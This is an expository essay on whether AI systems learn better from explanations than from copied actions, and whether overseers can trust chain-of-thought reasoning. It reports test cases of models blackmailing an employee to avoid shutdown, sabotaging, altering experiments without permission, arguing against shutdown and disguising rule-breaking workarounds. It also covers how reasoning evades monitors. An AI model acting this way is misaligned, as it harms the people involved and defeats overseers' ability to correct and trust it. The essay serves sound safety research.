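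Suppose an interviewer had got the nurse to say, "He was talkative this morning and now he's gone quiet." This explanation includes the right cue, and a system that followed it would not transfer the patient who speaks little English just because he has answered in single words since he arrived. Now suppose the ward admits a man who cannot speak after throat surgery. In the morning he wrote clear notes to the staff, but by the afternoon his notes make no sense. "Talkative" and "quiet" don't apply to him, so the system would miss him. An action clone that had learned to look for the same words in the chart would miss him too.

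If the nurse had added that a sudden silence can mean a patient is becoming confused, and that confusion with a fever can be a sign of sepsis, her explanation would also apply to this man, even though his sign is different. But to give it, she has to know why her cue works, and she may not. The neonatal nurses could name "sick eyes" as a warning sign without necessarily knowing what made the eyes look that way.

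A reason can be too broad to be useful. "He's getting worse" applies to every patient the nurse has ever transferred, but a system can't learn from it which signs to look for. Even when the reason is well chosen, the system has to think of it at the right moment. A system that has learned about confusion, for example, still has to notice it in the man's handwriting. Hu and Clune's agent could act on good thoughts in the hardest missions, but it often failed to produce them itself.

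Designers will have to rely on more demonstrations for skills that nobody can put into words, such as how hard to push a colonoscope. The extra demonstrations help with new situations only if they vary in the right way. A thousand more patients like A would not teach a clone to ignore visitors, but a few who went quiet while their families were in the room might.

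## Does learning the reasons for good conduct work better than copying the conduct?

Demonstrations of good conduct can be as ambiguous as the nurse's transfers. If the assistant in the training data turns down every chance to cheat, a model that copies it may learn to be honest, or it may learn only to avoid the few kinds of cheating it saw. More varied demonstrations would help, but nobody can demonstrate the right response to every temptation an AI system will meet. Designers can also teach the model why the conduct is right and hope that it works out how to act in other situations. In 2026 several groups tested this on language models, and their results partly conflict.

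### Anthropic's staged dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude 4 models from taking harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, as they sometimes did in fictional tests. In one test, a model handling a company's email read that a man called Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model sometimes threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools such as email. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about AI.

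Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of test in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers' first remedy was close to plain action cloning. They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did not take the unethical option. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

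For the second remedy, the researchers gave the assistant extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people. With these instructions, the assistant discussed its values and ethics more often instead of simply ignoring the chance to misbehave. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. This training cut misconduct to about 3%.

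| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, right conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, with ethical reasons voiced | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of transcripts does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results.

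Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude first writes a separate chain of thought, so the reasons in all of these data sets appear in the answer the user sees. The second remedy is therefore a form of imitating explanations.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient data set, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. An automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now move faster than staff can approve a response. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why engineers, managers and perhaps regulators should make that decision together, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automation more authority.

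Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment, even though giving a user advice resembles the tests much less than the staged dilemmas do. The broader assessment matters because a model can learn to pass one kind of test without improving elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

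Claude wrote the advice conversations by drafting a user's question, revising it, and answering it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the question revision, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

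### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit that conclusion, but their experiments also changed things other than the reasons.

The extra instructions also affected what the assistant did. In a transcript generated without them, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would "compromise my integrity". In a transcript generated with them, an assistant refuses to falsify performance data and also plans to document the situation openly, object to an unfair comparison and look for a proper channel. This is arguably better conduct as well as a better explanation. The first assistant also gave a reason, so the experiment compared transcripts containing fewer reasons with transcripts containing more.

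The final rewrite is also hard to interpret, because Claude could have used it to improve the advice or the tone as well as the reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep every recommendation unchanged and remove only the reasons.

The expert was also a language model, Claude, which wrote the conduct and the explanations together, often with instructions about which values to express. Unlike the nurse, it did not have to remember why it had acted. These transcripts, like the planner's thoughts in Hu and Clune's gridworld, show how much good explanations can help. A designer who collected explanations from people might get worse ones, such as "Fast breathing and a fever".

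The tests cover only some of the ways a model can misbehave, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations they did not test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports that several later Claude models blocked or altered an experiment without permission, although the models told the team.

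Good conduct can also spread to new situations when training doesn't include reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the staged dilemmas improved faster. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that directly rewarding beneficial traits also improved conduct across different domains and tests.

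### A smaller test of the same idea

In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy (*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) tried the approach on small models, where they could easily vary the data. They first trained a model to box its final answers. All the training questions were about math, but they wanted it to do this for every kind of question. In some versions of the data, they put the same sentence before every response.

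| Sentence added to the training answers | Boxed answers to non-math questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The statement about boxing helped most, but a sentence that explained nothing had much of the same effect, and De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other neutral sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Some of the benefit of adding explanations may therefore come from changing the form of the answers. The statement was also more a rule than a reason, because it did not say why anyone would want a box.

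Their second experiment comes closer to the cleaner comparison that Anthropic's work lacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote advice on subjects such as food, pets and pest control that took animal suffering into account. A stripped version kept the same recommendations but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the full version expressed more concern for animals in answers to new questions than models trained on the stripped one. This shows that the reasons had an effect of their own, but only on what the models wrote. A model that had merely learned to mention animals would also have scored well.

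The third experiment taught a model to argue against being shut down. Again, the training answers that gave the most explicit reasons, here for keeping the model running, produced the strongest effect. Training on reasons can evidently teach bad conduct as well as good, so a designer needs to check the reasons in the data as carefully as the actions.

### The same demonstrations, different lessons

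In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the explanations from the demonstrations. They first took a model trained only on general text and trained it on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on example conversations. They hypothesized that demonstrations leave open which general lesson the model should learn, and that the documents can settle it.

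In the simplest example, two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, were first trained on different documents and then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the second copy's documents attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

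This is better evidence that reasons affect what a model learns than Anthropic's staged dilemmas are, because the demonstrations were identical. Models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations adopted the values less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the full effect.

Li and colleagues then tried using the method to prevent misconduct. They wrote a spec that explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations that followed the spec. In the test, the model managed a company's email and discovered there that it might be replaced. It could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

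| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that included a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Training on demonstrations alone took 10 to 60 times as many to match the combined method, depending on the model and on whether the demonstrations included a chain of thought. But the advantage can disappear when demonstrations are plentiful. Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations, as long as they included a chain of thought, though a harder test might still have found a difference.

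Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than more detailed rules. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added reasons for them, and the third added enough subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% with rules alone to 2% with reasons and 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and 2% with subrules. Reasons therefore had some advantage over an equal amount of detail, but a designer who can only write more detailed rules should still expect an improvement.

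The documents may make good conduct last longer, too. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' models and trained them further on ordinary, unrelated questions. At its worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the model also trained on the documents. They ran this experiment only once. They also found that training on answers written by Claude made Qwen3-32B worse at difficult science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions restored most of that ability.

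### Insecure code for a legitimate purpose

An earlier experiment suggests that reasons can also change what a model learns from bad conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give users insecure code that the users had not asked for. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they trained models on the same code, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request let a model explain the code without assuming bad intentions.

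The control shows that a model can learn different lessons from identical outputs depending on the apparent reason for them. But the request that supplied the reason also changed the act. Giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for is helpful, while secretly putting the same code into someone's program is sabotage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could safely learn harmful acts if someone attached a good reason to them.

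Later tests also showed that the protection was incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that the control models wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones. Telling the control models that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, which has nothing to do with Nazis or medicine, brought back a small amount of broad misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with newer tests in *Conditional misalignment*. Their GPT-4.1 models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like the training requests. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero with either wording. The researchers saw no clear effect in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason seems to have confined the misconduct to situations like the training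 data without removing it.

### When demonstrations contradict the documents

In the cheese example, the demonstrations fitted both explanations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few demonstrations contradict what the documents teach. It used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a Charter, which rules out unqualified crews and then favors the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Other models read about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

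The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on cases where the motives conflicted, the version that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

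A simplified calculation shows why so few examples can matter so much. Let $C$ stand for following the Charter, $M$ for maximizing profit, and $D$ for the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(M \mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is what the documents contribute. If both motives predict every demonstration equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the final odds depend only on the documents. Suppose the documents made the Charter a million times more likely than profit as the motive, and each conflicting demonstration is twice as likely under profit. The models saw 164 such demonstrations, but twenty would be enough to bring the odds back to about even, because $2^{20}$ is about 1.05 million.

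Neural networks do not literally calculate these odds, but the formula helps explain why 2% of the demonstrations could matter so much. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so every informative example conflicted with the documents. On this view, the models learned what the demonstrations showed. This is still a problem for developers, because real training data will often contain a few examples that favor the wrong motive.

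Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that nobody demonstrated. They divided the Charter into seven clauses and demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without working through any cases. In another experiment, with an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

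These tests examine stated rules and motives more than reasons. The documents gave the clerks the aim of applying the Charter exactly, so the reason for any one rule was mostly that the Charter contained it. Li and colleagues' documents explained why each rule made sense, which might help more with rules that nobody demonstrates. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, using published methods, and they expect AI companies to have better ones.

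### Reciting principles without following them

The models that switched to profit still remembered the Charter and, in ordinary conversation, described and endorsed it about as often as the models that still followed it. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning and let a model reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

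Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorize the constitution in this way. When they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the words. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about its values differently depending on whether it was asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues' overall impression is that teaching principles together with demonstrations works best.

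Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar view in June 2026, after training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and on conversations that demonstrated them. Their early models could list the traits before reliably displaying them. The demonstrations improved conduct on all four safety tests, while the documents helped on most. The demonstrations also had side effects. After training on one set meant to teach it to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification even about "What is 1+1?"

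Explanatory documents have worked worst without demonstrations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose the right action. The documents also explained why the AIs had avoided the alternative. The model then learned to solve math, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. It behaved better in some chat tests than a model trained without the documents, but so did a model trained on documents about AIs that misbehaved. In realistic tests of models acting as agents, neither set of documents made a significant difference overall. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents alone worked far less well than documents and demonstrations together.

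Even without special training, models often act on different values from the ones they state. Huang, Qin and colleagues (*Knowing But Not Doing*, 2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and achievement, and then had them choose actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values a model reported and the values its choices reflected averaged 0.32. For the 47 people who took a shorter version of the test, it was 0.41, so models trained on human explanations may inherit some of the gap between stated values and actions.

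Thinking about values first does not reliably close the gap between a model's stated values and its conduct. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten values they would encourage when advising someone, then checked which values appeared in their advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first lowered the score by about 0.04 in three of the models and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash.

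A low score can be acceptable, because good advice needn't mention every value the adviser holds. But GPT-4o's final answers regularly left out some values that had appeared in its reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues tried correcting the reasoning and, separately, the finished advice. Correcting the advice brought it closer to the stated values, so a developer who teaches a model good principles still has reason to check the advice the model gives.

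## Can an overseer rely on an imitator's explanations?

A system that states its reasons before it acts gives people a chance to catch a bad plan and fix the error behind it. Suppose a model on the surgical ward writes "Fast breathing and a fever" and proposes moving a patient to intensive care, but someone has mistyped his temperature of 36.1 °C as 39.1 °C. A doctor who reads the explanation can check the patient, find no fever and correct the record before anyone moves him.

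But the repair works only if the explanation influenced the model's decision. If the model chose the transfer for some other reason, it will still propose it after she corrects the temperature, probably with a new explanation.

### Stopping an agent by reading its plans

Hu and Clune tested this kind of oversight on the gridworld agent they had trained on a planner's thoughts. They first measured how often the agent announced its actions, other than simple movement, before taking them. It announced nearly all of them, even in missions much harder than those it had trained on.

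They then declared an act forbidden and halted the agent whenever it wrote that it was going to perform that act. In separate tests, they forbade it to touch anything red, to pick up any ball, and to pick up the object its mission required it to fetch. Halting prevented almost all of the forbidden acts in each test, including the last, which was the most demanding because training had strongly encouraged the forbidden act. The agent didn't need retraining, so a designer could change the list of forbidden acts at any time.

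The thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find and correct faults. They learned why their early agents got stuck by reading the agents' thoughts, and they could steer the finished agent by replacing its thoughts with the planner's.

This is a favorable case for several reasons. The thoughts in the training data were the plans that had produced the actions. The part of the agent that chose each action received the current thought as an input, and using it was an easy way to predict the planner's next move. The sentences followed fixed rules, so a monitor could recognize a forbidden plan from a few words. Nothing in the training rewarded the agent for writing one thing and doing another. A model trained on a nurse's explanations would not be guaranteed any of these advantages.

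### Two gaps between words and reasons

An explanation on the ward can misstate the reason for a decision in two ways. The nurse may not give her real reason, as when she cites patient A's fever and leaves out his silence. The imitator's explanation may also not give the imitator's real reason, whatever the nurse's reason was.

Closing the gap between the nurse's explanations and her actual reasons does not close the same gap in the model, or vice versa. A model might learn to transfer every patient with fast breathing and a fever, and give exactly that as its reason. Its explanation would be faithful, although the nurse does not decide that way. Another model might learn from a nurse who describes her reasons perfectly, yet copy her sentence about a talkative patient going quiet while basing its decisions on whether the patient has visitors. A designer who wants to capture the nurse's judgment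 has to worry about the gap in her explanations, which psychologists have studied for decades. A doctor who has to approve the model's decisions needs to know about the gap between the model's explanations and how it actually decides.

Useful reasoning can still be unfaithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned a better path even where its written reasoning was unchanged or worse, so its driving had evidently improved in some way that the reasoning did not show.

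### Two structures that fit the same data

In a situation $s$, a model's explanation $x$ may help to determine its action $a$, or the model may settle on the action first and fit an explanation to it:

$$p(x \mid s)\;p(a \mid s, x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a \mid s)\;p(x \mid s, a)$$

Either product can match any record of which explanations accompany which actions, so such records can't show which structure is at work.

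In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with similar charts, the nurse writes "Fast breathing and a fever" for 60 and transfers 48 of them. She writes "Comfortable" for the other 40 and transfers none. Two models could reproduce these figures exactly and still respond differently when someone changes the explanation before the model chooses an action.

| | Reason determines action | Action determines reason |
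|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing "Fast breathing and a fever" and transferring | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.48 × 1 = 0.48 |
| Chance of transfer after someone substitutes "Comfortable" | 0 | 0.48 |
| Chance of transfer after someone substitutes "Fast breathing and a fever" | 0.8 | 0.48 |

An explanation can appear before an action without having determined it. A language model may settle on its answer internally before it writes the first word of its chain of thought. In many real systems, the action probably depends partly on the written explanation and partly on the situation directly.

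Foutter and colleagues set a strict standard for faithfulness in driving models. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, and the camera images must not restore the original plan by another route. They show that a model meeting this standard always gives explanations that agree with its actions, but that the reverse does not hold. An overseer can therefore use a mismatch to detect an unfaithful model, but can't conclude that a model is faithful because its explanations and actions agree.

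### Changing the reason to see what happens

Researchers have tested language models in this way since 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no single test is enough, because a chain of thought can mislead its reader in different ways.

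| What is wrong with the text | How to test for it | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| It justifies an answer the model had already reached | Add a cue that changes the answer | The text does not mention the cue |
| Writing it helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or delete steps | The answer does not change as the words would suggest |
| Its exact wording carries hidden information | Reword it without changing the meaning | The model does worse |

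In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models that write an explanation before planning a path. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with dots, changed the maneuver it called for, or swapped in a sentence from another scene. Any change of wording can slightly change a model's planned path, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

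The figures below come from one set of real driving scenes. The first three rows show the average shift in the planned path as a share of the shift that blanking the cameras caused. The last row shows how often the car ended up on the side its unedited explanation had named.

| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation deleted | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Maneuver rewritten | 10% | 15% | 19% |
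| Sentence from another scene | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Car went to the stated side | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA shows why agreement between words and actions is weak evidence that the words guide the actions. Its explanations described its driving path well, so a passenger comparing the two would have found little wrong. But changing what the explanations called for changed the path less than removing them altogether. The path seems to have depended more on having some text in that position than on the text's content.

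The Alpamayo models reacted more to content, but the side they named predicted the side they reached no better than chance. That measure is crude, since a car that swerves around a stopped truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the planned path. Even in a faithful model, reversing a small swerve should move the path much less than driving blind, so comparing different edits to the same model is safer than treating 19% as a measure of faithfulness.

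Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. When they erased something the model had cited, such as a parked truck, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) was more critical, concluding that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was "ornamental". When it gave the model explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, the planned paths were nearly identical. The two studies disagree about how much the explanation affects this model's planned path, but both found that the camera images mattered far more. Such results are a problem for the common practice of treating the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable, which *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found in 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems it examined.

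### Following a hint without mentioning it

With language models, researchers more often change the question than the reasoning. They add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A, and check whether the model switches to A and whether it mentions the professor. Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 2023. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are models trained to think at length before answering. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), researchers in this line of work found that hints could strongly influence the models' answers but the models rarely mentioned them.

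The measured rate at which models admit to using a hint depends on the classifier used. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated classifiers to judge open-weight reasoning models. One rated 69.7% of the cases faithful and the other 82.6%. Their ratings differed most for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion.

Whether an overseer can rely on an imitator's explanations also depends on which text the overseer reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models that had followed a hint mentioned it in 87.8% of their chains of thought but in only 32.8% of the answers they showed the user. They almost never mentioned it in the answer alone. A developer who can read the full chain of thought can therefore learn much more than a doctor who sees only the final explanation.

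*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models tell users the reasons behind their answers. The researchers inserted a reason into a model's thinking, for example that it should not name Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had adopted him, and then checked whether the model disclosed it. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models did not disclose them. The explanation a user gets can therefore omit a reason that caused the answer.

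*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When models had room to write more, they mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought. For instance, a hint toward A might lead a model to look for arguments for A, and those arguments might then determine the answer. This is a fair defense of the text as a record of the computation, but an overseer reading it still wouldn't learn that the hint had influenced the answer.

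METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks a model's chain of thought should be judged by whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, not by whether it is perfectly faithful (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of its reasons. On this view, the scratchpad will contain evidence of any task for which the model needs it.

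### Does a hard task force the reasons into the open?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) develop this idea by distinguishing models that have to think in words from models that only tend to. A standard language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. To carry out a longer series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, the model must write some of it down, and for now people can usually understand what it writes.

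Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Some relevant reasoning can still happen inside the network while the text contains only harmless steps, and the most serious harms may not all require long reasoning.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the distinction in 2025 and found that models revealed their reasoning when they needed to write it down. Arav Dhoot repeated part of the work on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When using the hint required a calculation, the models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without the hint. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar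 result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitors were better at detecting conditions that shaped the intermediate reasoning than cues that mainly affected the final answer.

Bürger and colleagues found an exception that matters for medical decisions. They asked small language models to diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. They chose cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of naming the right condition without a chain of thought, so the chain of thought could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

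They then deleted one fact, such as the patient's sex, and counted how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If $p_1$ is the chance of the right answer with the fact and $p_0$ the chance without it, then at least this share of the right answers depended on the fact:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, $R$ is 0.2. At least one in five of its right answers then depends on knowing the patient's sex, and a chain of thought that explains the answers should give the patient's sex as a reason at least that often. Bürger and colleagues did not count merely repeating the patient's details at the start as an explanation.

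For the model Qwen3-8B, $R$ averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a note questioning whether the patient was taking thyroxine. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. To find out how these facts affected the answers, the researchers let the model reason without the fact and inserted it just as the model settled on an answer. The late insertion had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence must therefore have come from the fact's effect on the reasoning.

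The nurse's reaction to a silent patient may work similarly. A model trained on her cases could need its written reasoning to reach the right decision, and the patient's silence could influence that reasoning, even though the reasoning mentions only the vital signs.

These results are more consistent with the findings about hard hints than they seem. In the earlier experiments the model had to work through the hint itself, but it can use a patient's sex without working through it, even when the diagnosis takes many steps. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. If so, an overseer can expect to see a long plan but not a slight bias. Their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

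### The newest models write less down

The argument from hard tasks also weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on this in unusual detail. Researchers had Astra carry out tasks while a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. One version of the monitor saw only the chain of thought, another saw only the actions and final answers, and a third saw everything.

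Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, the difference mostly disappeared.

In a few tests, the gap did not close. When researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical argument. In some coding tasks, Astra described a rule-breaking workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol had more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a doctor reading the medical argument would be misled either way.

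Astra can also do far more without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that Astra was better than earlier models at keeping incriminating material out of its chain of thought when told to.

The trend extends beyond one company. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still readable and informative. Davies and Bearman also found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their models.

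### What human explanations teach a model to write

Most of these measurements concern reasoning that developers shaped largely by rewarding correct answers. Explanation imitation trains the model directly on the expert's words, and the explanation term in its loss, $-\log p(x \mid s)$, does not depend on how the model reached its decision. If the nurse cites vital signs whenever she transfers a patient, the model gets the lowest loss by citing vital signs, whether or not it used them.

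The model may therefore learn to give reasons that sound medically respectable, along with any real medical knowledge in the explanations. It may also learn which influences people leave out. Few doctors write that they agreed to a test because the patient insisted, so a model trained on their notes would be unlikely to write it either.

Collecting explanations after the fact adds to the problem, whether they come from an expert or from a language model that annotates recorded actions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *LeAct* that an explanation written for a known action can be plausible without any causal link to it. A model trained to write such explanations before it acts has learned from examples that were written after the action.

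The hint studies offer some indirect support for the idea that training text to look good makes it less candid. Korbak and colleagues note that developers reward final answers for looking helpful and harmless, but usually put much less direct pressure on the chain of thought. Models mentioned hints far more often in the chain of thought than in the answer, though a short answer also has less room for such details. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same decisions, one with human explanations and one without, and compare how faithful their reasoning is. None of the studies described here did this, so the effects of checking reasoning steps during training, known as process supervision, also remain disputed.

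Human explanations have the clear advantage that an overseer can read them. Korbak and colleagues worry that models trained only on whether they get the right answer may drift away from ordinary English, and training on human explanations should counteract that. But readable text can still leave out what mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate scores for legibility and for coverage, which is roughly how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A model that imitates the nurse's sentences could score very well on legibility and badly on coverage.

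### Overseeing a system that gives no reasons

None of the faithfulness tests relies on the model's own account of what influenced it. Bürger and colleagues found that patient sex mattered by deleting it and seeing the diagnoses change. The same experiment works on an action clone. A hospital could add a mention of visitors to the note in patient A's chart and see whether the chance of transfer falls.

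A computer can run such tests quickly when a chart contains separate facts. With 20 facts that can each be present or absent, changing every fact alone and every pair together takes 20 + 190 = 210 runs per chart. The pairs matter because the nurse's cue is a combination of two facts, that the patient was talkative and is now quiet. Pictures are harder to edit. Manalu and colleagues had to outline 157 objects in 1,332 video frames to test one model. Somebody also has to think of the right thing to change, and even an unfaithful explanation can help by suggesting where to look.

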